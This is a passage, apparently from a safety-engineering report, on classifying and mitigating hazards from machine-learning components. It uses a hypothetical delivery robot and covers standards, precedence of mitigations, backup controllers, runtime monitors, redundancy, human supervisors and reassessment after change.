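The Safety Critical Systems Club revised the document after several projects had tried it, which is more practical testing than most of these schemes report. But the club still considers the theoretical support much stronger than the practical support, and does not regard the objectives as "proven through use".

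### The same component under each scheme

Suppose a company sells a camera network that detects people and automatically stops or diverts a machine to avoid hitting them. The network doesn't change after training, nobody checks its decisions, and a person it fails to detect could die. The last column of the table shows how each scheme would probably treat it.

| Scheme | In place of a failure rate | Evidence | Uses left out | The camera network |
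|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR 5469 | Usage level and technology class | Existing standards, plus extra methods for Class II | No accepted methods for Class III | A1 and probably Class II, so possible with extra evidence |
| ISO 26262 and PAS 8800 | ASIL | Development methods and an assurance argument | No type of AI by name | ASIL D on a busy street, but possible with a good argument |
| ISO 21448 | Criterion for acceptable risk | Search for dangerous situations, and validation | Functions that do not depend on awareness of the surroundings | A missed person is a hazard even if nothing has malfunctioned |
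| EASA's 2024 concept paper | Assurance level and AI level | Learning assurance | Learning in service and, for now, Level 3 AI | Unlikely to be acceptable at first |
| ISO 14971 and its guidance | Severity, assuming that the software fails | Control of each risk and a justification of what remains | No type of AI by name | Highest software class, but possible if the manufacturer justifies the risk |
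| TR 22100-5 | Ordinary machinery risk assessment | Check for new or increased risks | Learning beyond set limits, and AI in safety systems | Not covered |
| SCSC-153B | Objectives, adjusted to how critical the component is | Evidence for each objective | No type of AI by name | Possible if the evidence is good enough |

The schemes all require close scrutiny of the network but differ on whether it may perform the safety function. A carmaker could argue for it as a safety mechanism under PAS 8800, while a machine builder using the same camera for the same purpose would find no guidance in TR 22100-5. An aircraft manufacturer would probably have to keep it in an advisory role. Some of this caution reflects the setting, since an aircraft in flight cannot stop safely as a car often can. But a factory machine can usually stop too, so the machinery exclusion is probably due more to the document's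 age and narrow purpose than to greater danger.

They also differ on what happens when the company retrains the network. A medical manufacturer with an authorised plan could release the new version after it passed the tests in that plan. A carmaker would have to validate the new version and revisit the assurance argument. Under TR 5469, the level and class could stay the same even if the new version missed twice as many people.

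## How mitigation guidance is written

A classification determines how much evidence the developers of the robot's network must produce. Someone must still decide what to change so that a wrong answer from the network doesn't hurt anyone, and describe the change so that others can build and check it. MIL-STD-882E ranks the kinds of mitigation and lists what to record about each one. But *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) points out that the standard does little to define specific strategies for each level of risk.

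### The order of precedence

The Department of Defense lists five kinds of mitigation in order of decreasing effectiveness:

1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing a design or material that does not have it.
2. Change the design so that the mishap is less severe or less likely.
3. Add engineered features or devices, such as an interlock that interrupts the events leading to the mishap.
4. Add warning devices that alert people to the danger.
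5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

Engineers move down the list when a higher rank is not feasible or does not reduce the risk enough. They may consider cost, schedule and performance, so it can be acceptable for a program to use the fifth and lowest rank. For catastrophic or critical mishaps, the program should avoid relying on that rank alone.

The standard does not explain this order, but the reason is fairly clear. Each step down usually adds something that has to work at the moment of danger. Nothing has to work if the hazard is gone, but an interlock has to operate when needed. A warning needs a working detector and a person who notices the warning, understands it and acts in time. A procedure needs people to remember it every time, often with nothing to prompt them.

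Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of dangerous situations. If it triggers an automatic stop that always works, the protection fails in 1 dangerous situation out of 100. If the same detector sounds an alarm instead, and the supervisor reacts in time nine times out of ten, the protection fails in about 11 out of 100 (1 − 0.99 × 0.9).

The ranking predates the current interest in machine learning. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), an earlier edition of the standard, had four ranks: design for minimum risk, safety devices, warning devices, and procedures and training. The current edition separates eliminating a hazard from reducing its risk by design.

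Engineered features, the third rank, are less dependable when they use learned components. For example, the failure rate of a neural network that uses a camera to stop the robot near people may be no better known than that of the network it guards. A well-tested procedure could work better than an untested network, so an assessor needs evidence about the particular measure as well as its rank.

### What an entry needs

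A program has to check both that a mitigation is in place and that it works. For example, an interlock that locks the wrong door is in place but doesn't work. An entry needs six parts so that someone outside the project can check both.

**The hazard and its cause.** These show which chain of events the measure is supposed to break.

**The required behaviour.** This is what the system must do, in terms that somebody can observe or measure.

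**The conditions** include the system's mode, its surroundings, and its hardware and software versions. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) illustrates their importance with the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its engineers had reused a software module from Ariane 4 that was needed only for alignment on the launch pad, and the module's record on Ariane 4 was no evidence that it was safe on Ariane 5. In flight, the module failed while converting a 64-bit number to 16 bits. The flight computer received the resulting diagnostic data and swung the nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket destroyed itself 40 seconds into the flight.

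Each mitigation measure needs a named person or office to carry it out, preferably by a stated point in development. For example, *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) sorts its mitigations for AI in air and missile defence into five phases, from early concept to operation.

The test needs a method and a pass mark, which the team should set before it sees the results. The military hazard record has a field for the method but none for the pass mark, so the team has to take the pass mark from the requirements the record refers to.

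**The risk before and after.** The military record has separate fields for the initial risk, the target and the risk during particular events.

The instruction "Ensure adequate training data" does not specify a hazard, a condition or an owner. No team can fail to meet it, because one with 500 images and one with five million could both call their data adequate. It would also fit any learned component in any industry, which usually means an entry is too vague.

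A better version for the robot might read: "Before each release of the network, the data team photographs 300 people on the delivery route on rainy nights. None of them appears in the training data, and an independent reviewer agrees that each looks like the recipient from the side. If the network accepts any of them, the robot does not deliver on rainy nights." This version includes a test that the network could fail and a consequence if it does. If the network accepts none of the 300 people, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about one in 100 on the error rate in those conditions. The reviewer still has to judge who looks like the recipient, and the test provides no evidence about fog.

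### The entry for the delivery robot

Nagy and Sivapragasam ask for enough mitigations to minimise the risk that either robot delivers to the wrong person. One could be a lock that opens only when the robot receives a code from the recipient's device. The entry below uses the invented error rates from earlier examples.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The robot is about to unfasten a hazardous package in front of someone other than the recipient |
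| Cause | The recognition network accepts the wrong person for any reason, including a similar side profile |
| Mishap | The wrong person receives the package (catastrophic) |
| Required behaviour | The package stays locked unless, in the last five seconds, the robot has received the one-time code for this delivery from a device within one metre. After two minutes without a valid code, the robot returns to the truck with the package locked |
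| Conditions | Every delivery, from loading to return, in all weather and light, including after a loss of power or radio contact. Lock software version 1.0, with any version of the network |
| Owner | Lead engineer for the lock. The dispatch manager issues the codes |
| Test that it is in place | 50 attempts each with no code, an expired code, another robot's code, and the right code from two metres away. The lock must never open. It must then open in all of 50 attempts with a valid code |
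| Test that it works | 300 staged deliveries to a stand-in while the recipient waits nearby with the device. The stand-in must never get the package |
| Risk before | 1D (serious) per delivery, and 1A (high) per year for the fleet |
| Target risk | 1E (medium) per delivery, and 1C (high) per year for the fleet |
| Assumptions | The robot meets a look-alike on one delivery in 1,000. The network accepts one look-alike in 100. The code check wrongly passes at most one in 100, independently of the network |

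The lock reduces the chance of a wrong delivery from one in 100,000 to one in ten million. A fleet that makes 20,000 deliveries a year would still have about a 0.2 per cent chance of a wrong delivery each year. That probability is in the "occasional" band of the military standard's examples, so the risk is high.

To bring the fleet's risk down to serious, the designers would have to get that chance below 0.1 per cent a year. The code check could then wrongly pass at most one look-alike in 200, and testers would need 600 clean trials instead of 300 to show this. Because the entry includes its assumptions, a reader can work this out and can see that the figures cover only look-alikes. A reflection that makes a stranger resemble the recipient would add to the risk by an unknown amount.

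The lock checks the code without using the network's output, so the entry applies to any version of the network. After retraining, engineers can keep the lock's test results but have to revise the estimate of pre-mitigation risk. They also need separate entries for bystanders within reach of an open package and for a recipient who pulls at a locked one.

The lock belongs to the third rank. The table shows an alternative at each rank, along with the lock itself.

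| Rank | Measure | What still has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard | Replace the hazardous contents with harmless ones | Nothing, as far as injuries are concerned |
| Change the design | Seal the contents in a container that only the recipient can open | The container |
| Add an engineered safeguard | Lock the package until the robot receives the code | The lock, the radio link and the recipient's device |
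| Add a warning | Alert a remote supervisor when the network is unsure of a match | The network's estimate of its own confidence, the video link and the supervisor |
| Use procedures and training | Train supervisors to compare every face with a photograph before the robot unfastens the package | The supervisors, on every delivery |

The first alternative may defeat the purpose of the delivery if the recipient needs the hazardous contents. Removing the network would not eliminate the hazard, because a robot that relied only on codes could still deliver to somebody with a stolen device. The supervisor gets no warning when the network is confidently wrong, so the warning is least useful for the errors that are hardest to foresee. The designers could combine several of these measures, and the sealed container and the lock would work well together.

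### When nobody knows the cause

A mitigation for a mechanical fault can often correct the cause. For example, an engineer who finds a corroded brake line can replace it. But if nobody has found what makes the network mistake one particular stranger for the recipient, the robot's designers cannot correct it. They can still limit what the network's output can do, and where and when the robot uses the network.

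For autonomous functions that affect safety, the Department of Defense recommends both human oversight and design limits. An operator can authorise the function or monitor it, and designers can restrict how long it runs, where it runs and how much control it has over the vehicle's movement. For example, the robot's network could be allowed to steer for at most five minutes, inside a mapped strip of pavement and at no more than a slow walking pace. Testers could check those limits with a clock, a map and a speedometer, without knowing what errors the network makes.

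When a person cannot authorise or supervise the autonomous function in time, the same guide suggests a "deterministic checkpoint", where a person or ordinary software reviews what the function plans to do. A software checkpoint gives the function a task, compares the resulting plan with the limits, and either authorises the plan or passes it to an operator for a decision. Engineers can analyse and test the checkpoint like any other program.

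The guide's example comes from ASTM F3269-17, a standard for uncrewed aircraft. A trusted monitor watches a complex function that engineers cannot fully verify, and simple recovery functions keep the aircraft within its limits.

A checkpoint's reliability depends on the information it uses. It can enforce a speed limit with a wheel sensor, but to confirm that the path is clear of people, it may need another camera network, which could have the same weaknesses as the first. Even a robot that stays within the limits, moving slowly on the right pavement, can knock someone over. The Department of Defense accepts that these measures do not fully prevent mishaps and presents them as a way to reduce their risk and severity.

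Limits on the operating domain can also be hard to enforce. The robot would probably need another learned component to enforce "Do not deliver in conditions unlike the training data." A clock and a simple sensor are enough to enforce "Do not deliver after sunset or when the rain sensor is wet," though this rule covers less.

Such a rule can be worth the lost deliveries. With the error rates in the earlier example, wet nights accounted for 1 per cent of the encounters with look-alikes but more than a third of the errors. If the operator cancelled deliveries in all rain, day and night, it would lose 10 per cent of the encounters and avoid about two thirds of the errors. The operator can calculate these figures only if it has measured the error rate in each condition. The cautious rule is to keep the robot at home in conditions that nobody has tested.

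### The Pentagon's precepts for unmanned systems

The guide contains 36 general rules, which the Department of Defense calls precepts. Nine cover program management, 12 cover operation in the field, and 15 cover design. An appendix gives the scope of each precept, the reason for it, some examples and detailed considerations. A program that departs from a precept should document its engineering reasons, and the authority that accepts the system's risks should review and approve any risk the departure adds.

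Some precepts are too broad to check. Under one, designers should minimise the risk of mishaps in every phase of the system's life. Under another, the program office should ensure that software with unpredictable behaviour is "employed safely". The most useful material is often in the appendix, which gives examples that an inspector could confirm. A system that fires a weapon should have at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent the firing. A safety-related command should require at least two independent, valid messages in the right order. The appendix also describes a ground vehicle that runs its stability checks on a different processor from its autonomous navigation.

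A precept can be checkable and still lead to a poor design. Under one precept, a system should go into a preset safe state after a serious failure. In an example from the guide, an unmanned boat did this when its steering cable snapped, and it spun in circles until it ran out of fuel. A remote shut-off switch could have been better. The robot's designers would similarly have to decide what it should do without a valid code, since standing still with a hazardous package might be worse than walking back to the truck.

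One of the clearest precepts is that newly learned behaviour should not affect safety functions until somebody has validated it. Another is that operators should be able to switch learning off. Switching it off also helps keep a fleet of identical robots consistent, because a robot that kept learning on its own could come to behave differently from the others.

The same precept becomes harder to follow at the validation stage, because the Department of Defense expects the validation to satisfy the usual level-of-rigor tasks. At index 1, neural network developers could therefore meet the precept only by keeping the new behaviour out of use or getting approval for different tasks.

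### Putting the requirements in a contract

The precepts mostly use the word "should", but a contract can oblige a company to deliver something. The AI development plan that Nagy proposes consists of five documents: a justification for using AI, a report on best practices, a report on measurements, a report on readiness for testing, and tables of the classes with missing or sparse data. He recommends keeping it separate from the ordinary software development plan because those plans have no common structure.

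Much of the guidance is written as questions, as are Nagy's level-of-rigor tasks. He calls the match between training data and stressful field conditions the "Achilles heel" of buying AI. He warns that synthetic data in particular may lack realistic background noise, which fairly describes the robot's problem.

A program office could turn many of these questions into enforceable contract terms. For example, Nagy asks whether an independent outside source will review the training, validation and test data. The contract could require that review, give the reviewer access to all three sets, and make acceptance of the network conditional on the contractor correcting any faults found. The program office would have to write these terms before signing, because a contractor could reasonably charge for adding them later.

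The wording of company policies also matters. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that OpenAI's rules for severe risks did not commit the company to any particular mitigation practice.

### AMLAS

Researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in 2021. The method starts from the safety requirements of the whole system and has six stages. Developers define the role of the machine learning component, turn the system's requirements into requirements for the model, specify and collect the data, train the model, verify it with data not used in training, and check it again once it is part of the system. At each stage they produce evidence and use it to complete part of a structured safety argument.

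Under this approach, training data are adequate if they meet the written requirements, and a reviewer can trace each requirement back to the hazard. For the robot, a system requirement to avoid wrong deliveries could become a model requirement to accept at most one look-alike in 100. That could lead to a data requirement for a set number of look-alikes in each kind of weather and light.

The developers still choose the numbers, so a complete argument can rest on a pass mark that is too low. AMLAS also takes the system's hazards from a separate safety analysis. If that analysis omits reflections on wet streets, the data requirements and tests are unlikely to cover them. AMLAS is therefore better suited to showing that a component meets its requirements than to limiting damage from causes nobody has identified, which is the purpose of the lock and the limits on movement.

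### The MIT repository

Much general advice on AI risk is less specific than this. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* is a database of 2,206 mitigations from 47 frameworks published between 2018 and 2026. Its researchers screened more than 12,000 records and asked 104 experts for further suggestions. They classified each mitigation by its aim, how it brings about change, who should act, at what stage, which risk it addresses and which risk-management function it belongs to. They also proposed a standard format for reporting mitigations, called PRIMER.

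The repository is useful for finding measures that a team has overlooked. It would be less useful to a safety engineer writing a measure for a particular machine, because the researchers left out documents about a single industry, type of system or risk. That rule would exclude guidance as specific as the precepts for unmanned systems.

Some mitigation guidance is only loosely tied to hazards. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks. Seven frameworks, containing 539 of the mitigations, explicitly matched measures to risks. Two matched them only by implication, and four, containing 71 mitigations, did not match them at all. The researchers also found that different documents used "red teaming" and "risk management" to mean different actions by different people, so two organisations could both report red teaming but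 have done different things.

A measure can be matched to a risk and still be impossible to check. For the risk of an AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, one framework in the collection lists the instruction "implement AI alignment validation system". This entry identifies a hazard but gives no required behaviour or pass mark. The table compares it with entries from the other documents.

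| Source of the entry | What it asks for | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Precept for unmanned systems | Minimise the risk of mishaps throughout the system's life | No, because there is no level at which the risk counts as minimal |
| Appendix to the precepts | Require two independent, valid messages for a safety-related command | Yes, by inspecting the design and sending faulty messages |
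| Nagy's development plan | Explain whether an outside source will review the data | Only whether the developer has answered, unless the contract requires a review |
| AMLAS, applied to the robot | Accept at most one look-alike in 100 in stated conditions | Yes, if the test data represent those conditions |
| Framework in the MIT collection | Implement a system to validate alignment | Not until somebody defines the system and what it must detect |

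### Does the guidance change designs?

An entry that somebody can check may still have no effect on what engineers build, because they might have fitted the lock anyway or written the entry after finishing the design. These documents offer little evidence about whether entries change designs. The Department of Defense bases its design precepts on experience and lessons learned, and Nagy developed his advice using an invented system. The MIT AI Risk Initiative states that its repository does not show which mitigations organisations use or how well they work.

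*When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) extends the earlier MIT classification with measures that organisations took in real AI incidents. These additions can show which measures are feasible under pressure. To find out whether the measures worked, researchers would also need to know what happened in similar cases without them.

In a direct test, several teams would receive the same specification for a delivery robot, but only some would receive the guidance. Reviewers who did not know which teams had the guidance could then count the hazards each design controlled and record the rank of each measure. A cheaper study could use existing records. The military record logs every change to a hazard entry, so researchers could check when each mitigation appeared and whether the design changed afterwards. SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026), from a US research centre for systems engineering,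 describes a similar practice for AI, in which engineers treat fallbacks, alerts and ways to disable a model as traceable parts of the design. With records like these, researchers could distinguish a lock engineers added because of the guidance from one that was already in the drawings.

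## How much risk a mitigation removes, and for how long

After engineers add a mitigation, the assessor has to enter a lower likelihood. For the robot's lock, the assessor divides the chance of a wrong delivery by 100. This assumes that the code check wrongly passes only one look-alike in 100, and that it fails independently of the network. Tests of the lock can support the first assumption, but the second is harder to check and can matter more.

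According to *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software with learned components, most mitigations make harm less likely by adding independent conditions that must occur before the system becomes hazardous. Suppose two detectors each miss 1 per cent of dangerous cases. If their errors are unrelated, both miss the same case 0.01 per cent of the time. In general,

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses a case the first has missed

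If two detectors each miss 1 per cent of cases and their misses are independent, 0.01 per cent of cases get past both. If the second instead misses 30 per cent of what the first misses, 0.3 per cent get past both, which is thirty times as many. Testing each detector separately would not reveal this, because the second can still have an overall miss rate of 1 per cent. Adding a third detector that misses 30 per cent of the cases that get past the other two lowers the figure to 0.09 per cent, still nine times the figure for two independent detectors.

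To measure how much two detectors' misses overlap, testers need cases that the first detector missed. By the 3/n rule, the second detector must catch all of 300 such cases to show that it misses at most one in 100 of them. If the first detector misses 1 per cent of dangerous cases, testers would have to run about 30,000 to collect 300 misses. Feeding the system wrong predictions on purpose is quicker, and *Safety* suggests doing this even in live products. But a wrong prediction injected on a clear day tests the second detector only in clear weather, so it provides no evidence about fog that blinds both detectors.

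A safeguard may also cover only some of the causes. If it covers a share c of them and misses a fraction m of those, the risk that remains is

(1 − c) + c × m

A safeguard that covers 90 per cent of the causes and misses one in 1,000 of the cases it covers leaves 10.1 per cent of the risk. The assessor can therefore divide the likelihood by about ten, and making the safeguard more reliable would hardly change that.

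### Backup controllers

In the Simplex architecture, a backup controller takes over from a learned one when the system gets close to danger. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches to the safe controller when the other's actions might be unsafe. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor also switches back to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable.

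Adding a monitor and a backup does not make the learned controller more reliable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as constraining the controller's authority rather than verifying the controller. An assessor should therefore look for evidence about the monitor and the backup.

The monitor has to act while the backup can still recover. Suppose the delivery robot walks at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react, and then slows down at 1.5 metres per second squared. It needs 1.05 metres to stop. A person walking towards it at the same speed covers another 1.8 metres in that time, so the monitor would have to act when they are 2.85 metres apart. A monitor designed only for stationary obstacles would act too late.

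A larger margin makes the robot stop more often. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, explain that the learned controller's freedom depends on how precisely engineers can calculate the states from which the backup can recover. Their design has several backups and calculates the safe region for the current context while the system runs. The design stayed safe when they injected faults, and it also protected a system whose main controller had learned by imitation.

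*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) extends a backup that brakes when a self-driving car's learned system misses an obstacle. The backup uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, and a conventional algorithm that is guaranteed to detect any obstacle whose height is at least kx + b, where x is the distance and k and b depend on the sensor and algorithm. From this, engineers can calculate a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time.

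The guarantee holds only if the sensors and brakes work and obstacles are stationary or moving away. It would not have covered the woman in Tempe, who was crossing the road. Bansal and colleagues say crossing traffic remains an open problem.

The earlier version of this backup also brakes for obstacles in other lanes. To reduce unnecessary braking, Bansal and colleagues let the backup use the learned system's lane detector, although safety standards normally prohibit such sharing. They model the effect with three probabilities: that a lane fault makes the car's plan unsafe, that an obstacle fault makes it unsafe, and that a lane fault spreads to the backup. The table applies their formulas to invented values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4.

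| What is faulty | Chance of an unsafe plan with no backup | With the earlier backup | With the backup that uses lane data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detector only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane detector only | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.28 |

The zeros hold only if the backup has no faults of its own and the obstacle detector fails alone. Bansal and colleagues call the two detectors independent because neither uses the other's output, but both use the same sensor inputs, so glare could disable them together.

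If the lane detector is also faulty in one out of ten obstacle faults, the earlier backup makes an unsafe plan about 50 times less likely after an obstacle fault, and the one that uses lane data makes it 18 times less likely. Bansal and colleagues describe the extra risk as marginal, which may be true if joint faults are rare enough. Their main simulations could not establish how rare joint faults are, because they injected the faults themselves, on roads with no traffic and in clear daylight.

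### Limits on actions

A limit on actions is ordinary code that compares each command with a fixed bound, such as a maximum speed, and blocks any command outside it. In the design by Bansal and colleagues, when a plan breaks any limits, the safety layer first reports them to the learned planner and requests a new plan. If the new plan also breaks limits, the safety layer applies its own safe action, such as braking.

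They prove that the final action always satisfies the limits if the check never approves an unsafe action and a safe action is always available. The second condition can fail outside a simple setting. For instance, a robot halfway across a road may be in danger whether it stops or continues.

Limits can reduce severity as well as likelihood. *Safety* illustrates this with an example from Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the STPA handbook. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve limits the pressure. Similarly, halving the robot's top speed cuts its energy in a collision at that speed to a quarter, regardless of why the network steered it towards somebody.

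Engineers can test a limit thoroughly. If they send 3,000 forbidden commands and the code blocks them all, they can infer that at most about one in 1,000 would get through. To estimate how much the limit lowers the likelihood of a mishap, the assessor also has to know what share of mishaps involve a forbidden command. If 60 per cent of simulated collisions happen above the new speed limit, the limit can at best prevent those, which would divide the likelihood of a collision by 2.5. The reduction would actually be smaller, because a slower robot would still hit some of the same people.

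Some designs use safety filters, which adjust commands instead of blocking them. Jäger and colleagues warn that these filters can cause chattering, where commands switch rapidly back and forth near the limit.

### Redundant models

A second network removes only the errors it does not share with the first. If the robot's two networks shared two thirds of their errors, as the copies of ResNet-50 did, requiring both to accept a person would reduce the likelihood of a wrong acceptance by only a third. *Safety* recommends redundancy mainly for random hardware errors, which are much less likely to occur in both copies at the same time.

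Developers can try to reduce the overlap by using different data, designs or suppliers. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues tested how well this works by comparing more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Sharing a developer or a design increased the overlap, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. This is good evidence that buying from another supplier does not make errors independent, although the results do not give the chance that a second model fails where the first has failed, and recognition networks may behave differently.

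Adding a different kind of sensor is more promising than adding another of the same kind, because it can remove a shared cause of failure. For example, darkness affects a camera but not lidar, although heavy rain can affect both.

The robot's developers could measure how often both networks make the same error. Suppose they collect 300 look-alikes that the first network wrongly accepted, and the second accepts 60 of them. The second network then misses 20 per cent of the first one's errors, with an upper confidence limit of about 25 per cent, so a cautious assessor could divide the likelihood of a wrong acceptance by four. Requiring both networks to agree would also make the robot refuse more genuine recipients, possibly up to 4 per cent if each network rejects 2 per cent.

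### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can reject an input before the network's answer causes harm. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, divide such monitors into three types and build one of each for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing.

| What the monitor checks | How it works in the runway system | What it can miss |
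|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Compares the aircraft's position and angle with set ranges | A foggy image taken from a normal position |
| Similarity to the training data | Measures brightness, colour saturation, the amount of detail and the number of edges | A familiar-looking image that the network gets wrong |
| Behaviour of the network | Compares values near the network's output with those recorded during correct detections | An error that produces ordinary values |

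The first type uses explicit rules, so engineers can verify it like other software. It can also expose mistakes in the data. Dario and colleagues found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 images supplied for training were within the operating domain they had defined, and they removed the rest.

The second type learns its limits from the training images and rejects the most extreme values. If each of the four checks rejects 1 per cent of ordinary images, together they could reject up to 4 per cent of them.

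Unfamiliarity is also a poor predictor of error. Dario and colleagues note that a network can handle some inputs that differ from its training data and fail on others that resemble it. Suppose 40 per cent of a network's errors occur on unfamiliar images. A monitor that recognised 99 per cent of unfamiliar images would still miss about 60 per cent of the errors, so the assessor could divide the likelihood by only 1.7.

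Dario and colleagues judge a monitor by how many dangerous images it rejects, how many it accepts, and how many safe images it rejects. Suppose a network is wrong on 50 images out of 1,000. If the monitor rejects 40 of those 50, it removes 80 per cent of the errors, which justifies claiming a fivefold reduction in risk. If it also rejects 95 of the 950 images the network gets right, the aircraft loses one good image in ten. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies similar measures to a car and describes the ideal monitor as one that intervenes only when necessary.

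The factor of five holds only if the system can do something safe after a rejection. A robot may be able to wait, but an aircraft close to the ground needs another way to find the runway or must abandon the landing. The figure also applies only to disturbances like those in the test. Dario and colleagues tested runways that were absent from the training data and added artificial blur, fog, noise and brightness.

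### Human supervisors

A supervisor is another layer, so an assessor needs to know how many of the system's errors the supervisor corrects. People who are good at a task can do much worse when a machine helps them. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students without an automated aid responded to 97 per cent of the events. Students with a very reliable aid responded to only 59 per cent of the same events when the aid failed to point them out. Researchers call this over-reliance on machines "automation bias".

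Drivers who are watching the road can also fail to prevent a crash. In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues reported a test-track study of 76 drivers supervising a highly reliable automated car. After about 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a large bag. Twenty-one drivers crashed into the object while looking at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limitations to some of them.

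Experience makes people better at catching an AI system's mistakes, but not enough to make them reliable. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, the radiologists gave the right rating about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced 46 per cent.

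| Situation | Machine errors that people failed to correct | Factor by which supervision reduced errors |
|---|---|---|
| Students whose aid missed an event | 41% | 2.4 |
| Drivers whose car ignored an obstacle | 28% | 3.6 |
| Most experienced radiologists, given a wrong suggestion | 54% | 1.8 |
| Least experienced radiologists, given a wrong suggestion | 80% | 1.2 |

Some of the radiologists' errors were ordinary disagreements about difficult images, since they also misread about a fifth of the images when the suggestion was right. The driving figure is also uncertain because, with only 76 drivers, the share who crash could plausibly be as high as 39 per cent, which would reduce the factor to 2.6.

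Unless a program has tested its own supervisors, these results justify dividing the likelihood by at most two or three. For the robot without a lock, dividing by 2.6 would lower the chance of a wrong delivery from one in 100,000 to one in 260,000. Both figures are in the "remote" band, so the supervisor would not change the risk level.

The supervisor's performance also depends on how good the network is. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. People missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. Targets became 50 times rarer, but the number missed fell only about twelvefold. Improving the network may therefore make its supervisor less effective, and an assessor who keeps the supervisor's old figure would then overestimate how much the risk has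 fallen.

A program can justify more credit by testing its own supervisors. It could stage 300 wrong acceptances during ordinary shifts, without warning, and count how many the supervisors miss. If they miss 15, the estimated miss rate is 5 per cent, with an upper limit of about 8 per cent, which would support a risk reduction factor of 12. The staged errors would have to be rare, because supervisors who saw one every few minutes would be far more alert than usual, so the test would take many shifts.

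### What should reopen an assessment

A reduction in likelihood applies to the system engineers tested, under the test conditions. Some changes to the system or conditions invalidate only part of the evidence, so the assessor has to know what each figure depends on.

| Change | What to measure again | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the network | Its error rate, the errors it shares with a second network, and any monitor based on its internal values | Tests of the lock and of fixed speed limits |
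| The operator adds a new district or season | How often the robot meets look-alikes, the network's error rate there, and the monitor's false alarms | Tests of the lock, if its radio works in the new conditions |
| The robot carries a heavier package | Its stopping distance, and how badly it could injure someone | Tests of recognition, if the camera's view is the same |
| One supervisor watches ten robots instead of one | The share of errors that the supervisor corrects | Tests of the automatic safeguards |

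The monitor in the first row is easy to overlook because nobody has edited it. Dario and colleagues point out that each trained network has its own set of inputs that it handles correctly. A monitor built from the old network's internal values may reject inputs that the new network handles well, or accept inputs that the new network gets wrong.

Changes in the surroundings are harder to notice than changes that engineers make. At 20,000 deliveries a year, the robots with the lock should deliver to the wrong person about once in 500 years. If that rate rose tenfold, the operator would still expect to wait 50 years for the first mishap. An assessment should therefore have an expiry date as well as a list of changes that reopen it. The operator could repeat the test with 300 recent photographs each year, and sooner if the route or the season changes.

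Congress has considered a similar rule for weapons and for AI that influences decisions about the use of force. A May 2026 draft of the annual US defence policy bill, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would require periodic reviews of approved systems and procedures for material changes to "software, models, data, or operational context". However, the stated purpose of the procedures is to field changed systems rapidly, and the draft lets the department decide how much evidence each change needs.

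### Change plans for medical devices

Medical device makers can agree on that evidence before they make a change, using a predetermined change control plan that the US Food and Drug Administration authorises. The agency reviews each plan together with the application for the device.

Each plan has three parts. The first lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining a model on images from a new type of scanner. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it against set pass marks and releasing the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another. The manufacturer cannot use the plan to release a version that fails the tests. The device must keep its intended use, and a change outside the plan may need a new application.

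The robot's developers could write a similar plan for retraining the network with new images of the same streets. The plan might require each version to reject all 300 look-alikes in a test set that was not in the training data, to check that its error rate is below one in 100. The plan would not cover a new city or camera.

Such a plan should also limit the number of attempts. A network that wrongly accepts one look-alike in 100 has about a 5 per cent chance of passing the test by luck. If the developers trained ten equally poor versions and tested each on a fresh set of 300 look-alikes, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one passed. If they reused the same photographs, they could gradually adapt the network to them. The plan could require the developers to report every attempt and to confirm a successful one with a second, unused set.

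Even a well-designed plan cannot by itself reveal changes in the world. The operator could pass every test in the plan using last year's photographs, even if people on the route have since started wearing a new style of coat that makes more of them resemble the recipient.

### Learning from incidents

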